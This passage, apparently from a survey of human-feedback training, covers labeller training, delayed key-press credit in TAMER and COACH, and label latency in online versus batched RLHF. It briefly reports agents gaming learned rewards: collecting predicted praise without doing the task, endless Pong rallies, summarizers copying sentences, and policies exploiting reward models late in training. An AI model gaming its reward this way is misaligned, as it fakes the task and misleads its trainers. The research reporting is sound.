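| New question, game with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% → 61.2% | No | Mixed |

Showing the numbers and training people had large effects on the answers. Changing a few words raised the match with partial return by about ten points, but had no clear effect on the match with regret. This may be because people already lean towards regret. In every experiment that tested both standards, the control group's answers matched regret more often than partial return. Wording can also have unintended effects. Asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" barely changed how well the answers fitted change in expected return, but made them fit the regret formula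 significantly better.

Training people to follow a preference model did not always produce a better reward model. People trained to use partial return did so, but the reward models trained on their answers did worse than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the choice of clips. Comparisons between clips with the same number of moves can't determine the zero point of the reward scale, which in this game affects the best way to play. If moves don't lose points, reaching the goal quickly has no advantage, and the van may score higher by never reaching it. Only comparisons between clips of different lengths can rule this out, and the experiment had few of them. When the researchers added 50 artificial labels for pairs in which one van reached the goal early, the partial-return results improved in every group.

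The learned-reward results are weaker evidence than the changes in the answers, because the researchers judged the learned rewards by looking at graphs and ran no significance tests. In the space game, regret training improved the learned reward without making the answers fit regret better. With ten people in each group, that improvement may be due to chance. The researchers suspect that the answers did not change because learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired participants. People in that group did report more difficulty concentrating than those trained on partial return.

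In the question experiment, the researchers discarded the data of 33 out of 60 participants who failed the checks on attention and understanding, so the results come from the people who understood the game best.

### Whether training changes what people value

One objection to this kind of training is that it teaches people to suit the algorithm. Labels are supposed to reveal what people want, but a labeller who follows a taught rule may only be reporting the rule. The experiment gives this objection some support. After the training, participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The regret group averaged 6.3, but the partial-return group averaged only 4.2. The partial-return group still followed the rule in three-quarters of their answers, so some of them probably gave answers they didn't believe in.

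Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they aim to change only how a person turns values into a choice, not the values themselves. Someone asked which of two meals tastes better, and then which is healthier, can give different answers without their tastes changing. Similarly, a driver who cares about points throughout can report either the points so far or the quality of the driving. Given the question the labeller answered, the software can infer the same values from either answer.

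The researchers also considered whether their methods had just taught people the game better. In that case, they argue, one group's answers should have fitted both formulas best. In the three main experiments, each group's answers fitted its own formula best. But the training may have improved people's understanding of the game as well as moving their answers toward the formula. The researchers discarded 9 of 19 people from the control group for inattention or poor understanding, but only 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret.

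Their data cannot show whether the training changed participants' values or only how they expressed them. The values in this experiment were point scores, which the researchers chose and taught to everyone before the steering began. The answers changed while these scores stayed the same, which shows that expression can change by itself. But nobody measured what participants cared about before and after the training, and different people took part in each group. People who judge chatbot answers bring values that no researcher has assigned. If training shifted those values, or led labellers to adopt the trainer's standard, the labels could look the same as if only expression had changed. To separate the two, researchers would need to measure the same people's values before and after the training, using a method that did not depend on the taught rule.

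Labellers can also answer differently depending on what they know about the purpose of their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work by Treiman, Ho and Kool in which people changed their responses when they believed an AI system would learn from their answers. Some overrode their own judgment to teach the system a norm they thought it should have.

### Option order and reply speed

Labellers might favour the option on the left, or the chatbot that replies faster. None of the experiments above measured either effect, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues guarded against the first in their training and question experiments by showing the two clips in random order. If a labeller who can't decide always picks the left-hand clip, random order spreads the resulting mistakes over both options.

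On a site where visitors watch two chatbots write their replies, a vote for the faster one may partly reflect impatience. Shuffling which side of the screen each chatbot appears on doesn't remove this effect, because the faster one is faster on either side. The site could avoid it by showing neither reply until both are complete. The *DxHF* experiment did not have this problem, because its participants compared finished answers from an existing dataset.

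The evidence on how to order queries is so far only opinion. Users of the new screen in *FARPLS* rated the helpfulness of starting with clearly different clips 6.2 out of 7, but Lyu and colleagues did not test this ordering separately from the other changes. Shi proposes that AI systems summarize long outputs for labellers, mark possible faults, and display a model's intermediate reasoning, but reports no experiments on these ideas. Each would add another model's judgment to what the labeller sees, with the same risk as the pale grey claims in *DxHF*.

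## Feedback that arrives seconds after the behaviour

To train an agent live, a person can watch it act and press one key for "good" and another for "bad". If the agent acts four times a second and the person needs half a second to react, the agent takes two more actions before the person presses a key, so the software has to work out which action the person meant.

### How TAMER learns from key presses

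Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. A TAMER agent never sees the game's score. It learns a model that predicts the trainer's feedback, and repeats these steps:

1. For each action available in its current position, the agent predicts what feedback the trainer would give.
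2. It takes the action with the highest prediction.
3. If the trainer presses a key, the software compares the press with the prediction and adjusts the model to reduce the difference.
4. If the trainer presses nothing, the model stays as it is, because the trainer may be distracted or may have left.

The fourth step matters because people often give no feedback. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) reports that several TAMER studies found that people give plenty of feedback early in training and very little later.

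The agent doesn't need random exploration to discover new actions. If it keeps making a bad move, the trainer keeps pressing "bad", and the prediction for that move eventually falls below the prediction for another move.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the total of future rewards, but TAMER considers only the next press. Knox and Stone justify this by arguing that the trainer has already thought about the consequences. Someone who presses "good" when a Tetris piece drops into a gap is judging its effect on the rest of the game. Later versions of TAMER added up predicted future feedback. Poole and Lee (2021) report in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* that, because people tend to give more positive than negative feedback, some agents then learned to collect predicted praise without doing what the trainer wanted.

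Tetris suits TAMER because placing a piece is one action and takes more than a second, so TAMER can apply each press to the latest placement. After two practice runs, nine people each trained an agent. By the third game, their agents cleared an average of 66 lines. The best programs that learned without a trainer eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they learned nothing in their first 500 games.

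### Dividing a press among recent actions

Knox and Stone also tested TAMER on Mountain Car, a game in which a car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. The car acts about every 0.15 seconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions. The software therefore divides each press among recent actions, giving each one a share equal to the probability that the press was about it. For a press at time $h$ and an action that lasted from $s$ to $e$, this credit is:

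$$c \;=\; \int_{h-e}^{h-s} f(t)\,dt$$

The function $f$ is the delay distribution, which describes how likely each feedback delay is. If the press was about this action, the delay was between $h-e$ and $h-s$, and the credit is the probability of a delay in that range. Delays are positive here because the formula subtracts the time of the action from the time of the press. Poole and Lee subtract in the opposite order, so their delays are negative.

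Suppose delays are equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, each action lasts 0.25 seconds, and the trainer presses "good" at 1.00 second.

| Action lasted (s) | Delay if the press was about it (s) | Part of that range from 0.2 to 0.8 (s) | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00–0.25 | 0.75–1.00 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 0.25–0.50 | 0.50–0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 0.50–0.75 | 0.25–0.50 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
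| 0.75–1.00 | 0.00–0.25 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Each credit is the value in the third column divided by 0.6, the width of the distribution. The newest action gets little credit because the trainer has hardly had time to react to it. Telling the two middle actions apart takes more than one press, and the same action must not always have the same neighbours.

A simpler method assumes a fixed lag and assigns the whole press to the action that was under way that long ago. With a lag of 0.4 seconds, the press at 1.00 goes to the third action. If delays vary as in the example, this is correct 42% of the time, and otherwise the whole press goes to an action the trainer did not mean. A fixed lag works well when a person's delays vary by much less than the length of an action.

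In Mountain Car, 19 people trained agents with the credit rule. On average, these agents did better throughout than a standard learning program tuned to learn quickly. During the first five attempts, they also beat a version tuned for longer training, and after that the two were about equal. Knox and Stone did not train the car without the credit rule, so the experiment doesn't show how much the rule contributed.

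### Choosing the delay distribution

Ideally, $f$ would come from measurements of the trainer's own delays, but researchers have mostly assumed a distribution. Knox and Stone concluded from Hockley's 1984 study of response times in visual searches that nobody reacts in less than 0.2 seconds. For Mountain Car, they made all delays from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds equally likely. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced TAMER's simple model with a neural network that takes screen images as input, and assumed delays of 0.2 to 4 seconds.

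A wide distribution is more likely to include the action the trainer meant, but it gives that action less credit. When each action lasts 0.25 seconds, the four-second distribution divides the credit from one press among about 15 actions and gives most of them less than 0.07 each.

A narrow delay distribution can exclude the action the trainer meant. Suppose the software still assumes delays of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, but a slow trainer takes 1.1 seconds. A press at 1.00 seconds refers to something that happened before the first action in the table, so all the credit goes to actions the trainer did not mean. More presses don't help if the same action always follows the mistake. If a robot always recovers after a stumble and the trainer always presses "bad" too late, a TAMER agent will eventually learn to drop the recovery and try something else.

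Poole and Lee report that the Deep TAMER researchers compared delay distributions and found that a uniform one extending to four seconds worked well, while a gamma distribution did far worse. The gamma distribution has an average delay of about 0.56 seconds and gives less than 1% of the credit to actions more than two seconds old, whereas the uniform one gives them about half. Knox and Stone had drawn the same gamma curve to illustrate their credit rule. The game was Atari bowling, in which a throw and its result can be seconds apart, so trainers may have waited to see the pins fall. If so, the delay depended on the game as well as on reaction time. Poole and Lee say it is still an open question which distribution is best.

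In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa and colleagues (2018) tested randomly varying delays and found that late feedback can do more harm than good if a learning method treats it as immediate. Their own method assigns credit using an assumed delay distribution, and it still worked when the real delays followed a different one. The agent adds its estimate of future reward from the game to the predicted human feedback and picks the action with the highest total. It gradually gives the human feedback less weight, so a mistake in the delay distribution matters less as training goes on. The main evidence comes from simple grid games with simulated feedback, and Poole and Lee doubt that this feedback represents real people, who favour praise and change their standards over time.

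### Three ways to use the credits

There are several ways to train on the credit assigned to each action. Let $v$ be the value of a press, 1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", and let $p_i$ be the feedback the model predicts for action $i$.

Knox and Stone's original version applies the credits to the predictions. Each press produces one error:

$$\text{error} \;=\; v \;-\; \sum_i c_i\, p_i$$

The other version applies them to the presses. For each action, the software adds up the credited parts of all the presses that might be about it, and uses this aggregate as the action's label:

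$$\text{error}_i \;=\; \sum_j c_{ij}\, v_j \;-\; p_i$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the credit that action $i$ gets from press $j$. Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration*, used this version. Deep TAMER pairs each press with each recent action and weights the squared error by the credit:

$$\text{loss} \;=\; c_i\,(p_i - v)^2$$

In the worked example, suppose all predictions start at zero, the model stores a separate prediction for each action, and the software trains on that single "good" press until the predictions stop changing. The three versions first change the predictions in the same proportions, but their final predictions differ.

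| Credits applied to | Final prediction, two middle actions | Final prediction, first and last actions |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions (original TAMER) | 1.15 | 0.23 |
| Presses (aggregate) | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Squared errors (Deep TAMER) | 1 | 1 |

In the original version, the four predictions only have to match the press when combined. The aggregate method gives an action with little credit a label near zero, and pressing "good" twice in quick succession roughly doubles the label. Deep TAMER moves the prediction for every action with any credit towards the full value of the press, and the weights affect the final prediction only when presses conflict. If the trainer also presses "bad" at 1.50 seconds, the third action gets a credit of 0.08 from that press and 0.42 from the "good" press. Its aggregate label is 0.33, but the prediction that minimizes Deep TAMER's loss is 0.67.

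In a live session, the original algorithm updates once per press and may never get close to these end points. Deep TAMER gets closer because it stores past presses and trains on them repeatedly. Before the session, Warnell and colleagues also trained part of the network to compress each pair of screen images into 100 numbers, so that it had less to learn from the presses. After 15 minutes of feedback, their agents played bowling better than people, and often better than their own trainers. Earlier deep-learning agents scored only 35 to 70 out of 270, even with days of training. But Poole and Lee note that Deep TAMER struggled with more complex 3D games in later tests.

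### COACH and trainers whose standards rise

TAMER is designed to learn one fixed value for each action in each position, but a trainer may praise a clumsy step early on and punish the same step once the agent usually walks better. Poole and Lee link this kind of inconsistency to TAMER's tendency to forget what it has learned.

MacGlashan and colleagues introduced COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) in 2017. It treats feedback as a measure of how good an action is relative to the agent's current behaviour. In reinforcement learning, this measure is called the advantage. It is the total reward expected after an action minus the total expected from the agent's usual behaviour in that position. If an action leads to a total of 5 and the agent usually gets 3, the action's advantage is 2. When the agent has improved and usually gets 5, the same action has an advantage of 0.

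COACH has no model of the trainer and adjusts the policy directly. To credit earlier actions, it keeps a fading record called an eligibility trace:

$$z \leftarrow \lambda z + g, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, v\, z$$

For each action, $g$ is the change to the policy's parameters $\theta$ that would make that action more likely. The trace $z$ adds up these changes, and the decay factor $\lambda$ shrinks the older ones. When a press arrives, the software moves the parameters along the trace for "good" and against it for "bad", with a step size $\alpha$. If $\lambda$ is 0.8, the last four actions have weights of 0.51, 0.64, 0.8 and 1, oldest first. The newest action gets the most credit, even if the trainer had no time to react to it, whereas TAMER's rule gave it 0.08. A designer can correct for this by combining the trace with a fixed lag.

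Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, show that COACH can settle on a poor policy because it ignores how heavily the task discounts later rewards. They prove that a corrected version converges, though possibly only to a local optimum, for three kinds of feedback: immediate reward, agreement with a target policy, and advantage. Their proof for advantage feedback also explains why the eligibility trace can work. The trace still contains old actions, so feedback on later actions is credited to the old ones too. If the feedback equals the advantage, feedback on the later actions averages out to zero, so this extra credit adds random variation but no bias. The proofs assume that correct feedback follows each action immediately, so they don't cover delayed feedback.

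### How fast people can give feedback

Slowing the agent down makes attribution easier, at least in a simulation. To test how much time people need, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues asked online workers to watch an agent move through a maze and press one key for each correct move and another for each wrong one (*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, 2020). The agent moved correctly 80% of the time. After labelling moves at each speed, participants said whether they had been able to mark every action correctly.

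| Seconds per action | Responses | Said they could mark every action | Correct moves marked correctly | Wrong moves marked correctly | Average delay, correct / wrong moves (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 87 | 40% | 57% | 42% | 0.38 / 0.54 |
| 1.0 | 91 | 26% | 50% | 39% | 0.29 / 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 103 | 14% | 35% | 14% | 0.18 / 0.21 |

Most participants said that 1.5 to 3 seconds per action, or longer, would be ideal. Some of those who said they could mark everything were probably wrong, because if 40% had caught every wrong move at the slowest speed, the other 60% would have caught almost none. Inattention also lowered the share of wrong moves marked correctly. When Xu and colleagues removed sessions in which people had responded to fewer than half of the moves, that share rose to 53% at the two slower speeds, but only to 22% at the fastest.

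The delays in the last column are suspiciously short. An average of 0.18 seconds is below the minimum that Knox and Stone considered possible, and people are unlikely to react twice as fast just because the game speeds up. If the software timed each press from the latest move, a press made 0.6 seconds after one move could be recorded as coming 0.1 seconds after the next. Some of the errors at the fastest speed may therefore be good judgments assigned to the wrong move. For the same reason, researchers can't estimate the delay distribution from a fast game unless they already know which action each press was about.

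Xu and colleagues used these results to argue for reading feedback from the brain with electrodes on the scalp. According to Poole and Lee, the brain first responds to an error 0.08 to 0.3 seconds after it occurs. Key presses take longer, and their delays span a wider range. But the brain recordings are noisy, and software sometimes detects an error where the person saw none. The recordings also came from only five people, who watched an agent that acted every 1.5 seconds.

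### When the watcher waits on purpose

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, studied supervisors who take control of an agent when it goes wrong and steer it themselves. Sometimes the supervisors saw the agent drifting and deliberately waited to see whether it would recover. At other times they didn't react in time, or took over too late to prevent a crash. A delay distribution based on reaction time doesn't account for the deliberate waiting, because it assumes that people respond as soon as they notice a mistake.

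A takeover contains more information than a key press because it demonstrates the right action, but a late takeover teaches the wrong lesson. If a robot leaves its path and the supervisor takes over just before it hits a tree, the robot learns to avoid trees at the last moment rather than to stay on the path. Zhu and colleagues found that policies learned less from late takeovers than from prompt ones.

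One way to make better use of late takeovers is to assume that a supervisor mentally adds up the agent's recent errors and takes over once the total exceeds a tolerance. Afterwards, the supervisor reports roughly how tolerant they were. Suppose one stretch led to a takeover at a tolerance of 5, and another led to no takeover at a tolerance of 3. The first total was above 5 and the second was at most 3, so the first stretch must have contained more error. If the tolerances were swapped, either stretch could be worse, so the software would leave that pair out.

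The software turns the valid pairs into comparisons and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a cost for each action, much as Christiano and colleagues fitted rewards. It then trains the policy to copy the supervisor's actions and avoid those with a high cost, including in positions where nobody took over. In simulated driving and with a simulated humanoid, this led to fewer crashes than methods that ignored the delay. Delays were probably more regular in these simulations than in real supervision, because the researchers gave supervisors a target tolerance that rose during training. The method also depends on supervisors' reports of their own tolerance.

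### What recorded clips avoid and what they give up

*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) describes a way to turn live feedback into preference labels by comparing signals from within a short time window. A trainer whose standards rise over an hour probably applies much the same standard within a few seconds, so these comparisons should be more consistent than the raw signals. The conversion doesn't correct for delay, however, so a late signal can still be assigned to the wrong action.

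When labellers judge recorded clips, the software doesn't need a delay distribution, because each label is attached to specific clips. Labellers can also replay the clips or stop to think.

The disadvantage of recorded clips is that the agent gets no correction while it acts. Warnell and colleagues point out that the method of Christiano and colleagues ran about 10 million steps in a simulator while people gave feedback, whereas Deep TAMER needed a few thousand steps, no simulator, and only an ordinary laptop. The difference matters most for physical robots, which can't practise millions of times in the background. A live trainer can also see the effect of each press within seconds and change what to teach next. With recorded clips, the agent may keep practising a bad habit until the labels come back and the reward model has learned from them.

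## Waiting for labels while training continues

Labels may take minutes or days to reach a training system, even when labellers answer quickly. In the meantime, the system can pause training or continue with a reward model trained on labels of an older policy's behaviour.

### What each choice costs

Pausing training to collect labels wastes time for both the machine and the labeller. *RIME* (2024), which presents a method for training simulated robots on unreliable labels, describes such a setup with real people. The program saves pairs of clips and waits until a person has compared them, then updates the reward model and resumes training the robot. For one hopping robot, the labelling took about five minutes in all, but the labeller also had to wait whenever the robot was training or the program was preparing clips.

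Continuing to train while waiting for labels avoids idle time, but the policy may reach behaviour that no labeller has seen. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of RLHF for language models, points out that reward models become less accurate at high rewards. They learn from the initial model's responses, most of which deserve low rewards. Suppose every summary that labellers compared contained factual mistakes, and they preferred the one with fewer. Once the policy makes almost no mistakes, the reward model has little basis for choosing between its summaries, and something irrelevant, such as length, may decide the score.

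A system can also raise the penalty for drifting from the original model, which limits how far the policy moves before new labels arrive. This makes it safer to train for longer on old labels, but the policy improves less.

If a labeller preferred clip A to clip B last week, that preference probably still holds for those two clips, but it is less useful because the policy no longer does anything like A or B. Delay is a bigger problem for marks out of ten. Ziegler and colleagues tried them in an early version and found that labellers adjusted their standards as the policy changed, so a 7 from the start of training didn't mean the same as a 7 from the end.

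### Three processes at once

Christiano and colleagues trained the agent, collected labels and fitted the reward model in parallel, so the reward for the same behaviour could change while the agent was learning it. They therefore chose learning algorithms that cope well with a changing reward. On Atari, they also trained the reward model on the first labels before the agent began to learn, so that the agent was less likely to pick up a permanent bad habit from an untrained reward model.

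They planned for labelling to slow down as training went on. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained policy that acted at random. After $T$ frames of training, the labelling rate was proportional to:

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T + 2{,}000{,}000}$$

The rate thus falls to half after 2 million frames and to a quarter after 6 million. On Atari, the constant in the formula was 5 million, and 500 comparisons showed the behaviour of the untrained policy. Many labels came early, before the reward model had learned anything, and the rest covered behaviour that the agent learned later. The Atari reward model also trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones had enough influence. In a run with 5,500 labels, the oldest 2,500 were no longer used by the end.

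The contractors didn't keep to this plan. They signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet and worked at an uneven pace. If a contractor answers 300 queries in one hour and nobody answers any for the next ten, the 300 labels all cover about the same stage of training, and nobody corrects what the agent learns during those ten hours. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the uneven pace concentrated the labels on a narrow range of game situations. On most Atari games, agents trained on human labels did about as well as, or slightly worse than, agents trained on as many labels from a program that knew the true score, and they often only matched agents trained on 40% fewer program labels. The researchers name uneven pace as one possible reason, along with labelling errors and inconsistency between contractors. They also attribute the hopping robot's irregular progress to one contractor's departure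 from the usual schedule. Each of these results comes from a single run with human labels, and no experiment varied the pace alone, so it is unknown how much harm the uneven pace did.

The Pong experiment that led to endless rallies is better evidence that labels from the start of training are not enough. Its labels came immediately and without human error from the program that knew the true score, so the poor result can't be due to careless or slow labellers. An untrained Pong agent misses most balls and rarely scores, so the early clips probably taught the reward model much more about losing points than about winning them. An agent that keeps the ball in play forever avoids losing points, so it would do well under such a reward model. New labels on those rallies would have given the reward model a chance to learn that scoring is better.

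### A label schedule that can pause training

Ziegler and colleagues combined waiting with going on. They trained their language models for 2 million episodes, each consisting of one response to one prompt, and decided in advance how many labels the system should have before each episode $n$:

$$l(n) \;=\; N_0 \;+\; (N - N_0)\left[\,1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{2{,}000{,}000}\right)^{2}\,\right]$$

$N_0$ is the number of labels before training starts, and $N$ is the total by the end. Three-quarters of the new labels are needed in the first half of training, much as in the plan of Christiano and colleagues. If $N_0$ is 10,000 and $N$ is 60,000, the system needs 10,000 + 50,000 × 0.75 = 47,500 labels by the halfway point.

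If the system has fewer than $l(n)$ labels, training pauses until enough arrive. To keep labellers supplied with work, the software sends out another batch of queries whenever the total sent is below $l(n)$ + 1,000, so about 1,000 queries are awaiting labels when labelling is only just keeping up with the schedule.

Label latency depends on the length of this queue. By Little's law, the average number of items in a steady queue equals the rate at which they leave it multiplied by the average time they spend in it. If labellers answer 500 queries an hour and 1,000 are outstanding, the average latency is 1,000 ÷ 500 = 2 hours. At two minutes per response, about 17 labellers would be needed to reach that rate, and each query would spend almost all of its two hours waiting. A shorter queue would return labels sooner, but labellers would be more likely to run out of work.

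By the time a label arrives, the policy has changed. The next table shows how many training episodes have passed by then, assuming that labellers answer queries in order and that training runs exactly as fast as the labels allow.

| Training completed | Labels required | Episodes since the system issued the query |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 31,875 | 26,000 |
| 50% | 47,500 | 39,000 |
| 75% | 56,875 | 74,000 |
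| 100% | 60,000 | 283,000 |

The latency is two hours in every row, but the policy goes through more episodes in that time because the schedule collects fewer labels per episode. The longer delay in episodes does little harm if the policy has almost stopped changing, but if the policy finds a new way to exploit the reward model late in training, the correction will come late.

A label also has no effect until the system next retrains the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues trained it before the first episode and 19 more times during the run, spaced evenly by number of labels. In the example, that is about every 2,500 labels, or every five hours. This adds two and a half hours to the delay on average, so more than four hours pass between query and use. The last retraining would come after about 1.55 million episodes, and the reward model would stay the same for the remaining 450,000.

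Each time the researchers retrained the reward model, they started from the original language model and went once through all the labels collected so far. Because comparisons don't determine the zero point or the unit of the reward scale, a retrained model could have scored everything higher or lower than the one before. The researchers prevented this by rescaling the rewards so that those for the original language model's responses always had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

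Some queries also measured progress by showing two responses from the original model and two from the current one. The answers indicated how often the current model was better, and the researchers then added these labels to the training data.

### When fresh labels helped

Ziegler and colleagues also trained models offline, using only labels on the original model's responses, to test whether online collection was worth the extra effort. They then had three labellers compare the online and offline models on each of 1,024 texts and counted the majority choice. The TL;DR dataset contains Reddit posts, and the CNN/Daily Mail dataset contains news articles.

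| Task | Labels for each model | Online model preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing stories in a positive tone | 5,000 | 50% |
| Continuing stories with vivid description | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summarizing TL;DR posts | 60,000 | 64% |
| Summarizing CNN/Daily Mail articles | 60,000 | 65% |

The paper's table of results gives 64% for TL;DR and describes how the researchers counted. The introduction gives 71% without explaining the difference.

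Online collection made no clear difference on the style tasks but led to summaries that people liked better. Ziegler and colleagues suggest this is because the style tasks need very little data. The original model also already writes some cheerful and some gloomy continuations, so labels on its output may cover most of what the reward model has to learn. The summarizers, which ended up copying whole sentences, probably moved further from the original model's behaviour.

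The advantage in summarization is somewhat uncertain even after 1,024 comparisons, because two training runs with the same settings can produce quite different models. On TL;DR, the model trained online with 60,000 labels lost 60% of its comparisons with one trained on 30,000. More labels shouldn't make a model worse, so chance differences between runs may be nearly as large as the gap between online and offline training. On an automatic measure of overlap with human-written summaries, the online model led by 3 points on news articles and about 0.1 on TL;DR, but the researchers warn that the 3-point lead may be largely noise.

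### Quality checks that came too late

Ziegler and colleagues got their labels from Scale AI, a company that hires freelance labellers. Scale first had a few trusted people answer many queries, and kept the queries on which several of them agreed as test questions. It then mixed these with the real queries and removed freelancers who did badly on the test questions.

Such a check takes time. Suppose one query in ten is a test and the company wants 20 test answers before it judges anyone. A careless labeller will have answered 180 real queries by then. Fewer tests would not be enough, because even careful labellers often disagree on tasks like these. With batched collection, the company can hold back the 180 answers until the check is complete and send the queries to someone else. In the online system, the reward model could already have learned from them. Removing the answers at the next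 retraining would correct the reward model, but the policy would already have trained on the faulty scores.

The test questions also went out of date, because they all showed responses from the original model. At first they were indistinguishable from real queries, but as the policy changed, the real queries began to look different, and a labeller could in principle have taken care only with the tests. Ziegler and colleagues report that they often discovered a drop in quality only after a training run had finished. They had not told labellers to penalize copied sentences, and they say online collection made it harder to notice that labellers were rewarding copying.

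These problems also affect the comparison between online and offline models. The researchers initially thought online collection would be crucial, so they asked Scale for fast answers even in the offline experiments. Offline collection therefore had the disadvantage of old labels without the benefit of slower, more careful checks, which might have improved its results.

The online system was also hard to build and repair. An error in labelling, reward-model training or policy training could ruin the run, and the researchers often had to switch to offline training to find it. One bug reversed both the reward and the penalty for drifting from the original model. The text stayed fluent, but training now favoured whatever labellers rated lowest. The researchers had told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep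 and noticed only after training had finished. They suggest letting any labeller stop a run, as workers in a Toyota factory can stop the assembly line.

### Collecting labels in rounds

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that batched collection is the best compromise and planned to use it in future. In batched collection, developers collect labels on the original model's responses, train a reward model, and keep it fixed while they train the policy. They then collect labels on the new policy's responses and repeat the process with all the labels so far. At 500 answers an hour, a batch of 10,000 takes 20 hours, and adding a day of checks does no harm because no policy is training in the meantime. The computers can do other work until the batch is ready. Ziegler and colleagues cite 2016 work by Jiwei Li and others, who found that batched training did about as well as online training in simulated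 dialogues.

Developers of large language models adopted similar methods. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), crowdworkers on these projects typically talk to the newest model and compare its answers in weekly rounds. It also reports that the developers of Llama 2 began with 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets and kept them in the training data throughout. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) explains the preference for large batches by the cost of updating a language model. Updating after every label would keep the data fresher but would be far too expensive.

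*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's paper on the HH-RLHF dataset, reports that crowdworkers clearly preferred models trained with additional rounds of feedback to models trained only on the first dataset. The preferred models also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the fresh labels may not explain the whole difference. In a further comparison between two training runs, crowdworkers again preferred the policy trained on data that included the later rounds.

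They also worried that the responses would become too similar. RLHF tends to make a policy's output less varied, and comparing two nearly identical answers yields little information. The newest policy therefore produces the most relevant queries but not always the most informative ones.

Newer research on repeated rounds often uses no human labellers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses a much larger reward model to label the responses in each round, and each policy then trains from the same starting model. With simulated labels, researchers can measure the true reward exactly and repeat an experiment as often as they like. But these labels arrive immediately and don't come from a tired or careless person, so the experiments can't show how long a human round should last.

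Companies' practice doesn't settle the question either. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, nobody has released an open model with all its human preference data and collection methods. He adds that developers use "on-policy" loosely for preference data, to mean responses from the current family of models. A label can therefore count as on-policy even if the response came from an earlier version.

### Going on when labels are missing

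*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot-learning method in which the program requests 20 labels after every 50 attempts at the task. If the labeller doesn't respond within 30 seconds of seeing a query, the program skips the rest of the batch and continues training.

Skipping a label does little damage because the labels don't set the reward. A labeller sees two situations the robot has reached and says which is closer to the goal. The program uses these answers to choose promising situations, and the robot returns to one of them and explores at random from there. It then learns from its own recordings by treating each position it reached as if that had been the goal. If it tried to put a sock in one corner and dropped it in another, it has still learned how to reach the second corner. Missing or wrong labels make the robot explore less useful places,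 but they don't train it to pursue the wrong goal.

This worked with real people giving labels at a very slow pace. In one experiment, 109 volunteers in 13 countries gave 2,678 labels whenever it suited them, and a simulated robot arm learned to open a series of kitchen doors. A physical robot, starting from five demonstrations, learned to pick up and place objects from about 130 labels over 20 hours (30 according to the paper's appendix). Torne and colleagues also used simulated labels in a small maze to test how often to ask. When the agent asked more often, it needed fewer attempts but more labels. They recommend asking more often when training a physical robot, because its time is usually scarcer than the labeller's. The method only works for tasks in which success means reaching a particular state, so it would not suit training a chatbot to give helpful answers.

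Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, describe a labelling platform for tasks where the labels determine the reward. They argue that alternating between training and labelling is too inefficient for practical use, so their system does both at once. In their demonstration, a simulated two-legged robot first explored for 20,000 steps. The software then added 20 pairs of clips to a queue every 10,000 steps, and labellers answered when they liked. The software retrained the reward model after every 50 new labels.

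It also recalculated the rewards of the robot's past behaviour. The learning algorithm trains repeatedly on stored actions, each saved with the reward it received at the time. After new labels arrive, the reward model may score an action such as leaning forward differently. Without the recalculation, the policy would go on learning from the old rewards long afterwards.

The robot learned to do repeated front flips from 200 queries, which allows for only four retrainings. Yuan and colleagues show this on video but don't report a comparison with a system that stops and waits, so the demonstration doesn't show how much time they saved or whether stale rewards affected the result. The software picked clips at random from everything stored, including old behaviour, although the platform also offers a setting that favours recent clips.

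When labels arrive after random delays, the labels received so far over-represent older queries. Suppose the system issues 100 queries a day, and labellers have answered 90 of yesterday's and 50 of today's. A reward model trained on these labels gives yesterday's policy almost twice as much weight as today's. One remedy is to divide each label's weight by the probability that a label of its age would have arrived by now. Today's labels then count 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 times each and yesterday's about 1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11 times, so each day has a total weight of 100.

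*Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) applies this idea, called inverse probability weighting, to a simpler problem than RLHF. A program repeatedly picks two options, receives a comparison after a random delay, and tries to learn which options are best. The weighted methods did better than the alternatives in simulations and in a search for good language model prompts. The paper also proves limits on how much the delays can worsen performance. It leaves other patterns of delay, and reinforcement learning itself, to future work. In RLHF, weighting by age alone might not be enough. If labellers take longer over difficult queries, the missing labels will mostly be for those queries, and giving extra weight to labels for easy ones won't replace them.

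### Labels without a wait

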